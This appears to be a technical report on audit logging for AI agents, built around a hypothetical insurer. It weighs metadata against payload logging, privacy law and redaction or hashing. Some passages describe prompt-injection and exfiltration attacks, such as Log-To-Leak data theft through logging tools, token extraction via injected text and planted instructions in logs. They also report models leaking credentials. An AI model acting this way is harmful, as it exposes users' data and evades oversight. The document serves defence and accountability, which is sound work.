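**Context compaction** replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, which can lose instructions. In a test of several summarising methods, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If the customer had written "never use my work address" at the start of a long session, the model might generate an email to that address 50 calls later because the instruction was no longer in its context. A payload log would show the email, but not whether the model had ignored the instruction or no longer had it. The insurer would need to fix different software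 in each case.

Some harnesses can roll back a failed series of steps. They remove the abandoned text from the conversation, but the server that runs the model may still hold calculations based on that text in its KV cache. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these leftovers changed a decision that should have been protected from them. Even a complete copy of the request to the model would not have shown what had influenced the decision, because the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in long sessions where the server keeps its state after an aborted step.

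### A test of records made of hashes, labels and links

Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every such change as well as for every tool call. Each record contains identifiers and hashes of the pieces of text involved, labels for their source and sensitivity, and links to where each piece came from. It also contains the approval in force, how many times the agent has used it, and the checks that the harness ran. Tool arguments, full transcripts and dropped instructions go into a separate store with restricted access. The records averaged 524 bytes.

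To test the design, they built a reference program and ran 240 multi-step sequences through it. Half were harmless. The other half contained faults from six families, with 20 sequences each:

- a planted instruction with a forged source
- a user's constraint lost in a summary
- a merged memory that had lost its limits
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
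- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry spans:

| Log | Faults found | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Their records, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Their full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

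The fixed checks missed only cases in which a summary had paraphrased a constraint until its meaning was lost. A language model had to compare the constraint with the summary to catch those. The OpenTelemetry spans led to false alarms because they contained no durable approvals, so permitted actions looked unauthorised. Missing approvals also caused false alarms in the experiment by Kekatos and colleagues.

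Shah and Kathrotia also removed fields from their records to see which ones mattered for finding the faulty step. Removing the links and labels for pieces of text caused the largest drop in the share of correctly identified steps, from 98.3% to 48.3%, although the links contain none of the text they connect. Removing the approvals and the identifiers of saved states reduced the share to 65.0%, and removing the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite reduced it to 83.3%.

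This is encouraging for metadata-only logging, but Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, the fields and the logs for comparison. Each fault family corresponds to something their records were designed to capture. At least three of the six occur between tool calls, where a tool-call log has no entries. The tool-call log found 20 of the 120 faulty runs (16.7%), the size of a single family. The 98.3% score is for faults the designers had anticipated, so it is weak evidence of how well their records would reveal others. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing with live models in production.

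The records also depend on the harness, which read the full payload to label sources as untrusted and check whether constraints had survived. The experiment supports logging the findings of those checks and storing the text elsewhere. It doesn't show that an investigator could reach the same findings if no person or software had read the text.

### Right answers without evidence

A reader who has the payload can still draw an unsound conclusion. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave parts of agent records to two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked whether the models' answers followed from what they had received. The study included no human investigators.

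The records came from 64 runs in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the harness had asked the agent to explain itself and to list the inputs it relied on, using short identifiers such as "in-3". For one value in each run, often the account number for a payment, the readers had to answer these questions:

1. Did the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contained it?
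3. Which of those records did the agent cite as its basis?

In one case, the agent read a bill with an account number on it, sent money to that account, and cited "in-3". The citation most likely refers to the bill, but only a table that links identifiers to records can confirm it. In the main experiment, the readers always received the tool log and the agent's explanation, and sometimes also this table, which contained no text from the documents.

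In 28 of the 64 cases, the third question could not be settled without the table, and the correct answer was then that the evidence was insufficient. The readers rarely gave it:

| Reader | Table | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but matching the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
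| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

(Luna's remaining two answers with the table were wrong in other ways.)

Of Sonnet's 26 guesses, 22 were correct, but nothing in the material showed which four were wrong. An insurer that has to tell a customer where her data went needs to know that. Counting only correct answers would have missed most of the problem. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to 49, and the number that the supplied evidence justified from 26 to 49.

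Without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so their agreement did not show that an answer was justified. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer every time, including when that meant declining to answer. For questions this mechanical, an investigator should probably use such a program rather than a language model.

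The experiment partly supports both sides of the dispute. The missing information was metadata, a row with an identifier and a location, and the full tool results could not replace it. But the second question required the payload. Using the tool log alone, Sonnet found every earlier occurrence of the value in all 64 cases and Luna did so in 60, because they could search the raw results. Adding the agent's explanation brought no improvement. The readers could not answer the first question without the user's request, however much other text they had.

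Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so their figures do not measure how often real logs lack such links. A citation shows only that the agent listed a record, not that the record influenced it.

### Why the results differ

"Metadata" covers very different things. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues use "runtime metadata" for timings and computing costs. Zavrak's metadata consists of a tool name, a number and a length. Shah and Kathrotia's records include approvals, labels and the results of checks, while the table in Yun and colleagues' study contains only links. A decision record falls somewhere in the middle, with verdicts and approvals but, in its basic form, few labels.

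The more important difference is when the content is examined. Zavrak's detector had to infer an attack from whatever traces it left in the metadata. Shah and Kathrotia's software examined the text while it was available and recorded what it found. If the insurer's harness compares each recipient with the customer's file, its log is like the one their software produced, but if it records only that an email went out, the log is much closer to what Zavrak tested.

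The experiments also test different tasks. Zavrak's detector has to find harmful sessions among thousands that nobody has complained about. This is difficult even with content. XGBoost, which had the best AUROC on RAS-Eval, still flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions, so an agent with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce 710 false alarms daily. An investigator with a complaint already knows roughly which session to examine. Metadata may then be enough to find the right call, even if a detector could never have flagged the session from it.

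### Which questions need the payload

For the insurer's complaint, the questions sort roughly like this:

| Question | Can metadata answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which rule stopped c2, and who approved c3? | Yes |
| How many times did the agent use the approval? | Yes |
| Did c3 and c4 carry the same text? | Yes, with a suitable hash of the text |
| Did the mail go to the customer's own address? | Only if the harness compared the addresses at the time |
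| Could the other person's data have come from claim 4471? | Only with lineage and a report of what the claim contained |
| Had a summary dropped an instruction from the customer? | Only with a record of the compaction |
| Whose data was in the mail? | No, unless someone labelled it |
| What changed in the wording between c2 and c3? | No |
| What did a planted instruction ask the agent to do? | No |
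| What did the agent learn from claim 4471? | No |

Answering the last question requires the result of the call as well as its arguments. A request for claim 4471 looks the same whether the claims system returns one page about a broken window or a whole family's medical history. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 cases about the data that agents obtain, logs the name, arguments and result of every call but uses only the results to judge what the agent acquired.

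An investigator can sometimes get a payload from outside the agent's log. The person who complained has the mail and the claims system has the claim, so the decision records only need to identify them. This doesn't work for c2, which never left the harness, so once the transcript is gone, nobody can find out what the agent first tried to send.

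## Risks and legal limits of storing raw arguments and results

Investigators can answer some questions about the complaint only by reading the payload, so the insurer might decide to keep every payload. It would then also hold a great deal of material that no investigator will ever need.

### What payloads contain

Even the insurer's narrow agent can produce five kinds of sensitive data:

| Kind of data | Instance at the insurer |
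|---|---|
| Credentials | The access key that the harness attaches when it passes c3 to the mail service, which a log of the complete request would include |
| Personal data of the user | The home address that the customer typed into the chat and the agent copied into the email |
| Data of people who never used the agent | The names of a witness and a relative in claim 4471 |
| Business secrets | The sum that the insurer has set aside for the claim, which would help the other side in a negotiation |
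| Whole documents | The full claim file, with years of letters, when the agent needed only the claim's status |

The harness adds the access key in the first row after the model has written the call, so the model never sees it. But models also write credentials into arguments themselves, and a log of raw arguments would keep a copy of each one. The seven models tested in *CredLeakBench* (2026) disclosed credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes when the user had not asked the agent to log in anywhere.

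The insurer can replace a leaked access key within minutes, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. The tool's developer partly determines how much sensitive data the log collects. If "read_claim" can return only whole files, even a trivial question about a claim puts a whole file into the log.

### Data the tool did not need

Models add some sensitive data to the payload unnecessarily. In a small controlled test, Li and Xu found that 81 to 88% of calls contained at least one sensitive detail that the tool did not need. They wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and marked which details each tool needed. Three models received every request twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with explicit instructions to share as little as possible.

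| Model | Ordinary instructions | Privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

When the user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". Every request made this kind of mistake easy, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The models also date from 2024, and 20 requests per model are too few for precise percentages.

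Li and Xu's remedy is a program, ToolMinimize, that rewrites calls before the tool receives them. It looks for sensitive details and uses the tool's schema, along with rules for common types of tool, to decide which ones the tool needs. It can then delete a detail, make it more general, replace it with an invented value or shorten it. To measure the effect, they calculate a privacy cost for each call:

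PC = Σ S(p) × E × N(p)

The sum runs over all sensitive details p in the call. S(p) is the detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E reflects who runs the tool, from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company without a data protection contract. N(p) is 1 if the tool does not need the detail and 0 if it does.

In one example, an agent asks an outside weather service about "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Ave, NY 10065". The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which is all the service needs, and the total falls to 0.

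On 307 calls generated by the same three model families, rewriting reduced the privacy cost by an average of 88.9%, counting only the details that the program detected. All the rewritten calls were still valid, but that doesn't guarantee a useful result. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map searches from which the program had removed the address.

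The basic version would have done little for the insurer's emails because it treats the body of an email as necessary and leaves it unchanged. An optional extension uses GPT-4o to judge whether the task needs each detected detail. In one test, this eliminated the measured privacy loss from the 14 emails. The extension adds about 0.8 seconds per call and sends the sensitive text to another company unless the insurer runs the judging model itself.

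Rewriting also protects the log if the logging code receives the rewritten call instead of the original. But rewriting changes only the arguments. The tool would still return the text of claim 4471 to the agent, and a payload log would still store it.

### Why pattern matching misses a hospital's name

Many detection tools look for text with a recognisable form, such as a card number or an email address, or for names of people and places. "Memorial Sloan Kettering" is a public name that does not look like private data, but it becomes sensitive when the reader knows that the hospital treats cancer and that the user has an appointment there. Recognising this requires general knowledge as well as an understanding of the sentence.

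ToolMinimize tries to supply some of that knowledge with a list of sensitive facilities and a few associations, such as treating "bankruptcy attorney" as financial information. Such a list covers only what its developers thought of. In a test on 60 scenarios, the component for implied facts added just four detections to the 460 made by the other components. We can't tell from the count alone whether the scenarios contained few implied facts or the component missed most of them.

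Even among details that directly identify a person, the program found only 43.5% using patterns alone, and 73.9% when Li and Xu added a language-processing library to recognise names. It also raised false alarms on four of 20 harmless requests. An insurer that cleaned its payloads with similar software before storing them would therefore lose some harmless text and still keep some names and diagnoses.

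### What another copy adds

Copying claim 4471 and the email into a payload log adds risk even though the claims system and the recipient already have them, partly because the log combines data from systems with different access rules. An employee who may read outgoing mail may have no right to open health claims, but a payload log stores c1 and c3 next to each other. Li and Xu warn about outsiders who combine the arguments of several calls into a profile that no single call reveals. A payload log makes this easier for anyone who obtains it, because the arguments are already in one place.

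More people read logs than open the original files. They include developers looking for bugs, security analysts, and auditors. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for companies running agents on Amazon's cloud, warns that once personal data is in the log, "every downstream access becomes a data protection concern". Amazon sells a filter for removing such data, but the warning is still reasonable. Public authorities may also read the logs. *Accountability Capture* (2025) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act lets judicial and administrative authorities obtain records about a service's users, and argues that record-keeping can itself have harmful effects that need mitigation.

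If the insurer uses a vendor's tracing product, the vendor also has a copy, and its backup provider may have one too. When the insurer corrects or deletes a claim, the copies in earlier logs don't automatically change. AWS suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years, which may be longer than a company keeps some of the data they describe.

If the harness saves full transcripts, leaving raw arguments and results out of the audit log still leaves one extra copy of them. The insurer gets the full benefit of metadata-only logging only if it also limits its transcripts and debugging traces.

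### Credentials in debugging output

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents how easily a secret can become part of a payload. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. The researchers searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace for code that might expose credentials. They ran 3,156 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials, then reviewed by hand those that seemed to leak.

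Researchers confirmed 1,708 problems in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. In 437 of these skills, the cause was carelessness rather than malice. These 437 skills had 1,371 problems, of which 1,007 (73.5%) involved exposure through program output, typically from a debugging line that a developer had forgotten to remove.

One skill, "google-workspace", printed two tokens that grant access to a Google account. This would usually do little harm on a developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the output becomes part of the model's context. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their test environment that an attacker could then extract the tokens through text that the agent was processing. They ran the skills in Claude Code, so the tokens probably also ended up in its plaintext transcripts.

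In 77 skills, scripts passed credentials insecurely, for example as command-line arguments. Some frameworks record the command line as metadata about the call, so a metadata-only log could contain a password even though its designers chose not to store payloads.

The study counts skills that can expose credentials, so it does not show how often anyone exploits them. It does show that a secret is hard to withdraw after it has spread. Some developers removed credentials from their code after the researchers warned them, but the same credentials remained in over 50 independent copies. A credential in a log is also hard to withdraw if the log has been sent to a vendor or copied to a backup.

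### Abuse of the logging channel

An attacker can also misuse logging itself. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed that an agent can send data to an outsider through a logging tool while still completing the user's task, so completing the task is not evidence that the data stayed inside. They recommend requiring the software around the model (the harness) to authorise such extra calls. The insurer's harness, not the model, should therefore decide what goes into the log and where the log goes.

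Log text can also influence a model that reads it later. Suppose the insurer uses a second model to summarise each day's sessions, and a claim contains a planted instruction. A payload log would pass that instruction to the second model, perhaps months after the first agent read the claim. Decision records are less risky in this respect because most of their fields hold codes, numbers and identifiers, but a free-text field could still contain an instruction.

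### Duties under the GDPR and the AI Act

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data wherever a company stores it, including in logs. The AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk AI systems.

The GDPR allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (minimisation) and to keep that data only as long as necessary (storage limitation). It also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which translates legal requirements into technical checks, applies minimisation and storage limitation to logs and calls for policies that keep only necessary records.

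Decision records contain personal data too, because the insurer can connect "user-208" to a customer and "employee-17" to a member of staff. A log of how quickly employee-17 approves each call also records that employee's work.

The GDPR also gives companies a reason to keep useful logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that companies have to identify data breaches, which is harder when several companies handle the data and have no shared way of collecting evidence. After the double mail, the insurer has to find out whose data it sent and may have to notify that person. If the log lacks the details needed for this, the insurer saves storage but the person whose data leaked is worse off.

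The AI Act's logging duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An insurer that builds its own agent can be both. Before considering these duties, it should check whether the agent is high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The support agent reads claims and sends emails, so it probably falls outside the insurance entry. *Authorization Architectures* notes that even a system in one of the listed fields is not automatically high-risk.

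If the agent were high-risk, the two laws would compare like this:

| | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | No more personal data than the purpose requires | Events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system (Article 12) |
| How long to keep it | No longer than the purpose requires | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Article 19 for providers, Article 26 for deployers) |
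| Erasure | On request in certain circumstances, with exceptions | No separate right to erasure in these articles |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I |

The dates in the last row are new because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

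Under the version of this amendment published on EUR-Lex, if someone puts a high-risk system into service before its duties begin to apply, those duties cover it only after a significant change to its design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) An agent that the insurer started using in September 2026 could therefore remain outside the logging rules for years, though this may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

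### Whether the AI Act requires payloads

The Act probably doesn't require companies to store every raw argument and result. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of "events". It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database, where the minimum covers only inputs that led to a match. The legislators could have used the same wording for all high-risk systems if they had wanted all their inputs logged.

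The logged events must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose and help identify situations in which it may present a risk. If an agent's main risk is sending health data to the wrong person, a log that shows only that the agent sent an email may not be enough.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that Article 14, on human oversight, provides a better reason to keep richer records. If people can't use a record to answer the question on which oversight depends, the paper argues, the record can't show that effective oversight was possible. At the insurer, the question might be whether each email went to the right customer. The argument calls for records that people can interpret, and raw text is only one way to provide them. People could also answer the question from a computed attribute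 showing that the recipient matched the customer's file, as long as the comparison was correct.

Under the amended Act, the Commission is to issue guidelines on several provisions, including Articles 12 and 26, which may provide a more definite answer. For now, the word "events" probably should not be read as a legal requirement to log payloads.

Logging payloads may even give the insurer a duty it did not have before. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs "automatically generated" by the system, as far as they control them. Taken literally, this includes payloads that the Act never required the system to log. If the insurer switched on payload logging as a precaution, it might have to keep those payloads for at least six months. A lawyer could argue that the duty covers only the events described in Article 12. The wording for providers in Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu)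 supports this argument because it refers back to Article 12, but the wording for deployers contains no such reference.

### When an erasure request meets a log

Suppose the agent is high-risk and the duties already apply. Three months after c1, the witness named in claim 4471 asks the insurer to erase her data. The claim is closed, and the insurer has no further use for her name.

The GDPR has an exception for data that a company must keep to comply with a legal obligation, and the insurer might cite the six-month minimum in the AI Act. But that minimum doesn't apply where other law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. Each rule seems to make an exception for the other, so their wording alone doesn't settle whether the insurer can keep the data.

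The GDPR exception covers only data that is "necessary" for the insurer's legal obligation. If the AI Act requires a record of events, the insurer can keep the decision record for c1, which does not contain the witness's name. It would be much harder to argue that the obligation also covers the full text of the claim. The insurer could therefore erase the payload and keep the record. This interpretation is not settled law, but it gives effect to both rules.

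The 2026 amendment fits this reading. It states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles. One of them lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. Articles 12 and 26 contain no similar permission to collect health data for a log.

However, if the witness's own data was in the double mail and she demands compensation, the insurer would have good reason to preserve the text of c3 and c4 until the dispute is over, because the GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs for legal claims. That would not justify keeping every payload from every session in case someone complains one day. If the agent is not high-risk, the insurer can't rely on the AI Act's minimum retention period and needs another legal reason to refuse erasure.

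Six months is only a minimum. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls it a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so an insurer may have to keep them longer. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for only 7 to 14 days, which is sensible for an extra trace but too short if the trace is the only log of a high-risk system.

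Even when the law is clear, the insurer may struggle to carry out the request. The witness has no customer number, so someone has to search the payloads for her name, and the search will miss a letter in which she appears only as "the claimant's sister". The insurer also has to reach the copies held by vendors.

For compliance logs, AWS recommends a setting that prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry before its retention period ends. This is useful for decision records, but a witness's name in such a log would have to stay there until the lock expired, even if the law required the insurer to remove it earlier. The insurer has to prevent this before it writes the first entry, for instance by redacting the text, storing payloads outside the locked log, or encrypting them with keys it can later destroy.

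## What to store in place of raw arguments and results

A log that nobody can change for years should not contain the witness's name or the text of an email. But if the entry has nothing in their place, the insurer can't even tell whether the two delivered emails had the same text. Possible substitutes range from a byte count to an encrypted copy in another system, and they differ in what an investigator can learn from them later.

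### Leaving the value out

Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running groups of agents, keeps payloads, including tool arguments, prompts and model responses, out of its audit log, according to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*. When a tool call ends, the platform records a sequence number, the user, the agent, the tool, the session and the duration. It also records, in a separate event, whether the user's permissions allowed the call.

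If a log omits raw arguments and results, nobody can steal a diagnosis from it, but readers also can't tell whether c3 and c4 had the same recipient or how the text changed after c2 was denied.

Payload data can still enter the log through other fields. When a call fails, Solace's event includes the error text. If a mail service returned "no mailbox for anna.schmidt@example.org", the log would contain a customer's name and email address. The insurer can avoid this by logging an error code from a fixed list and storing the full message with the payloads.

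A log can also leave out too much. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code's telemetry by default replaces the name of every tool on a user-configured MCP server with "mcp_tool". If the insurer's two tools ran on such servers, reading a claim and sending an email would appear under the same name. An administrator can turn on the real names, but the same setting also logs the arguments.

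### Sizes and labels

Claude Code's record of a completed call always includes the sizes of the input and the result in bytes. If the inputs of c2 and c3 have different sizes, the calls were different, but equal sizes do not prove that they were the same. The size of a very short value can reveal its content. For example, if a tool returns only "yes" or "no", a three-byte result must be "yes". Size ranges are safer than exact sizes for such values, as they are for sanitisation reports.

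A sensitivity label, such as "health data", identifies the kind of material a call handled. The harness can attach one to every result from a particular tool. Deciding whether to label the model's later output is harder, because the harness can't observe which results the model used. If the label spreads to everything the model writes after receiving a labeled result, an email that gives only a doctor's office's opening hours will count as health data. If it doesn't spread, an email that repeats a diagnosis from that result may have no label. Spreading the label is safer, but in a long session it soon covers every call.

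### Redaction by field name

Redaction blanks out selected values and keeps the rest of the call. The easiest way to select values is by field name, and products match names differently.

- redisctl, a tool for managing Redis databases, has an MCP server with an audit log. When that log includes arguments, it redacts fields named "password", "api_key", "api_secret" and "secret" at any depth, according to Redis' *Audit Logging*. The default list lacks "token", which one of the page's own sample configurations adds.
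- The security company Zscaler's MCP server redacts any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* accepts false positives as the price of this. An argument called "keyword" would lose its value.
- The agent framework Mastra treats "api-key", "api_key" and "Api Key" as the same name, as Mastra's *Sensitive Data Filter* explains. Its filter also looks inside text that itself contains JSON, according to Mastra. This is useful when a tool takes a whole document as one argument.

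These methods work well for a database password, which normally has its own field. They would do almost nothing for the insurer, whose email tool takes the arguments "to" and "body". Neither name matches Zscaler's list, so the log would contain the address and the entire letter. Zscaler warns customers that sensitive text outside credential fields will appear in the log.

The opposite approach is to redact everything except values known to be safe. Claude Code does this when an administrator sets it to log the company's settings. It exports most numbers, true/false values and choices from fixed lists unchanged, but replaces almost all other text with "[REDACTED]". A rule against reading a certain file becomes "Read([REDACTED])", so a reader can see that a restriction exists but not which file it protects.

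If the email tool gained a "bcc" argument, a list of forbidden names would let the address into the log, but a list of safe fields would keep it out until someone reviewed it. Numbers also need review. Claude Code makes an exception for two network port numbers, and the insurer would need one for settlement amounts.

### Redaction by pattern, and truncation

Pattern-based redaction searches text for recognisable forms, so it misses diagnoses written in ordinary prose. Even a fairly good detection rate can leave identifying details in most letters. If a letter contains four such details and the filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so about two in three such letters would keep at least one.

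The filter may also skip tool inputs and outputs. The monitoring service Sentry automatically removes card numbers, social security numbers and passwords from most of the data it receives. An earlier version of Sentry's *Data Privacy* warned that, by default, this scrubbing did not protect the fields for tool inputs and outputs. A team could have seen it work on ordinary error reports and wrongly assumed that it covered the agent's tool calls as well.

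Numbered placeholders make redacted text more useful. If a filter replaces every name in a letter with "[REDACTED]", a reader can't tell whether two mentions refer to the same relative. Placeholders such as "[PERSON 1]" and "[PERSON 2]" would make this clear without revealing the names.

Truncation stores only the beginning of a value. When an administrator turns on argument logging in Claude Code's telemetry, Claude Code cuts each value after 512 characters and the whole input at about 4,000. This limits the size of the log but does little for privacy, since a letter usually opens with the customer's name, address and claim number. An attacker can also easily hide part of a command by putting 600 harmless characters in front of it.

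A truncated entry should be marked as truncated. When Claude Code cuts a tool's output, it adds a flag and the original length. Filters for sensitive data should run before the cut, because a filter that runs afterwards may fail to recognise the first twelve digits of a card number.

### Why a plain hash is weak

A hash function turns a value of any length into a short fingerprint. The same value always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly calculate the value from the fingerprint. If the insurer logged a hash of each email's body, it could tell whether c3 and c4 had the same text without storing the text.

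However, anyone who obtains the log can hash guesses until one matches. A ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ possible values. At an assumed rate of 10⁹ hashes a second, trying them all takes

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

Other values at the same rate:

| Hashed value | Possible values | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit claim number | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| Address from a list of 2 million customers | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 milliseconds |
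| Standard letter with one of those 2 million names and one of 10,000 diagnoses | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 seconds |
| Random 128-bit access key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Hashing a letter, even a two-page one, doesn't protect it from someone who knows the template and can guess the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code sends a hash of a company's settings only if an administrator opts in, because someone could likewise recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

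The harness can add a random value, called a salt, to each input before hashing and store the salt next to the fingerprint. An attacker then has to repeat the search for each record, but recovering 1,000 phone numbers still takes less than three hours. Salting also gives equal values different fingerprints, so the insurer could no longer compare c3 with c4.

The other improvement is to use a deliberately slow hash function. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, one processor would take about 32 years to try every phone number, but just over two days to try the addresses of 2 million customers.

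### What a keyed hash changes

A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is an ordinary hash function, m is the value, and k′ is the key k adjusted to the length of H's input blocks. The constants opad and ipad are fixed, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ‖ joins them end to end. Hashing twice prevents someone who has seen one fingerprint from computing the fingerprint of a longer message that begins with the same text.

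A thief who doesn't have the key can't test guesses, even for a four-digit claim number, and a random 256-bit key is too long to guess.

A keyed hash still reveals when two values are equal. If one fingerprint appears as the recipient of 40 emails, a reader knows that all 40 went to the same address, and a reader who knows who received one of them can identify the recipient of the other 39. An argument with only two possible values produces only two fingerprints, and it is often easy to guess which value the more frequent one represents.

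Anyone with the key can run the ten-second search on phone numbers, so the people who read the log should not have the key. A separate service could compute the fingerprints, limit the rate of requests and record who made them. At ten requests a second, trying all phone numbers would take about 32 years, but an investigator could still check an address with one request.

Changing the key every month limits how long anyone can follow the same person through the log. But it also makes the same email look like two unrelated ones if it is logged on 30 September and again on 1 October. Each entry should record the key version so that readers don't mistake a change of key for a change of text.

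It is best to hash each argument separately. A single hash of the whole input would show only that c2 and c3 differed, whereas separate hashes could show that the address stayed the same and the body changed. They could not show how the body changed, because a hash changes completely whether the model removed a diagnosis or a comma.

### Putting equal arguments into one form

Hash functions work on bytes, and the same arguments can have different bytes:

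```json
{"to": "zoe@example.org", "body": "Hello"}
{"body":"Hello","to":"zoe@example.org"}
```

Two inputs that most tools would treat as the same can have different hashes, so the harness has to convert the arguments to one canonical form before hashing them. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a design that links an agent's claims to its sources and actions. Its canonical form fixes the order of the fields, the separators, the escaping of special characters, and the number format. Claude Code also sorts the fields at every level and removes spaces before it hashes a company's settings.

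The values 20, 20.0 and 2e1 are equal but can get different fingerprints because they are written differently. Some software also converts every JSON number to a format that cannot represent all whole numbers above 2⁵³ exactly. Two long policy numbers could then become the same number and get the same fingerprint, so it is safer to store identifiers as text.

Arguments that mean the same thing can have different canonical JSON. "Zoe@Example.org" and "zoe@example.org" normally reach the same mailbox, and leaving out an argument may be the same as giving its default value. Matching such arguments takes rules for each tool, like those that Xu and colleagues wrote to detect repeated actions. Every rule discards a difference that matters in some tools. Removing extra spaces is harmless in an address but can change what a Python script does. The record should include the version of the rules.

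Suppose the recipient hands over the unwanted mail and the insurer hashes its text. A match would be strong evidence that c3 or c4 carried that text. A mismatch would not rule that out, because a mail server can change line endings or add a footer.

A match also doesn't show that the content was right. The verifier in *Actions with Receipts* rejected all 144 records whose structure the researchers had damaged, but accepted all 16 in which they had worded a claim the source didn't support so that it would pass a simple word comparison. Likewise, only someone who can read the insurer's email can check whether it concerned the right customer.

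### A pointer to an encrypted payload store

For questions that require the text, the harness can encrypt the payload, put it in a separate store, and log only a pointer. Claude Code has a simpler option that writes the full text of each model request to a file and puts only the file's path and length in the telemetry. Logging only the path doesn't protect the file, so the insurer would have to add encryption, a deletion date and access rules.

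Each time someone opens a payload, the store should record who they are and which complaint they are investigating. Ideally, someone outside the agent's development team approves each request. While the payload exists, an authorised investigator can use it to answer any question that a payload log could answer.

The main risk is that a complaint arrives after the payload has been deleted, as when the store keeps payloads for 30 days and the recipient complains after six weeks. The insurer can choose a retention period by checking how long past complaints took to arrive, and it can suspend deletion for sessions already in dispute. Another risk is that every developer gets permanent access because it makes debugging easier, which would leave the store little different from an ordinary payload log.

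Outside auditors may need to check calls without reading them. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and Chang, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that converts each call into numbers and encrypts them. The auditor calculates similarity scores on the encrypted numbers, and trusted software on the organisation's side makes the final decision. On 1,252 test cases, SealCall had a mean F1 score of 0.840, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Encryption did not change the decision in any case the researchers measured.

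This protects the data from an auditor who follows the procedure but is curious about the contents. It would not help the insurer find out whose data was in the mail, because the output is a safety decision about the call.

### Deletion by destroying a key

Encryption with a different key for each record lets the insurer erase a payload without changing an append-only log:

1. The harness generates a random key for each call and encrypts the payload with it.
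2. It puts the encrypted payload in the store and the key in a separate key service.
3. It writes a log entry with a pointer to the payload and a hash of the encrypted version.
4. When the retention period ends, or someone has a right to erasure, the key service destroys the key.
5. The harness adds a new log entry recording the deletion.

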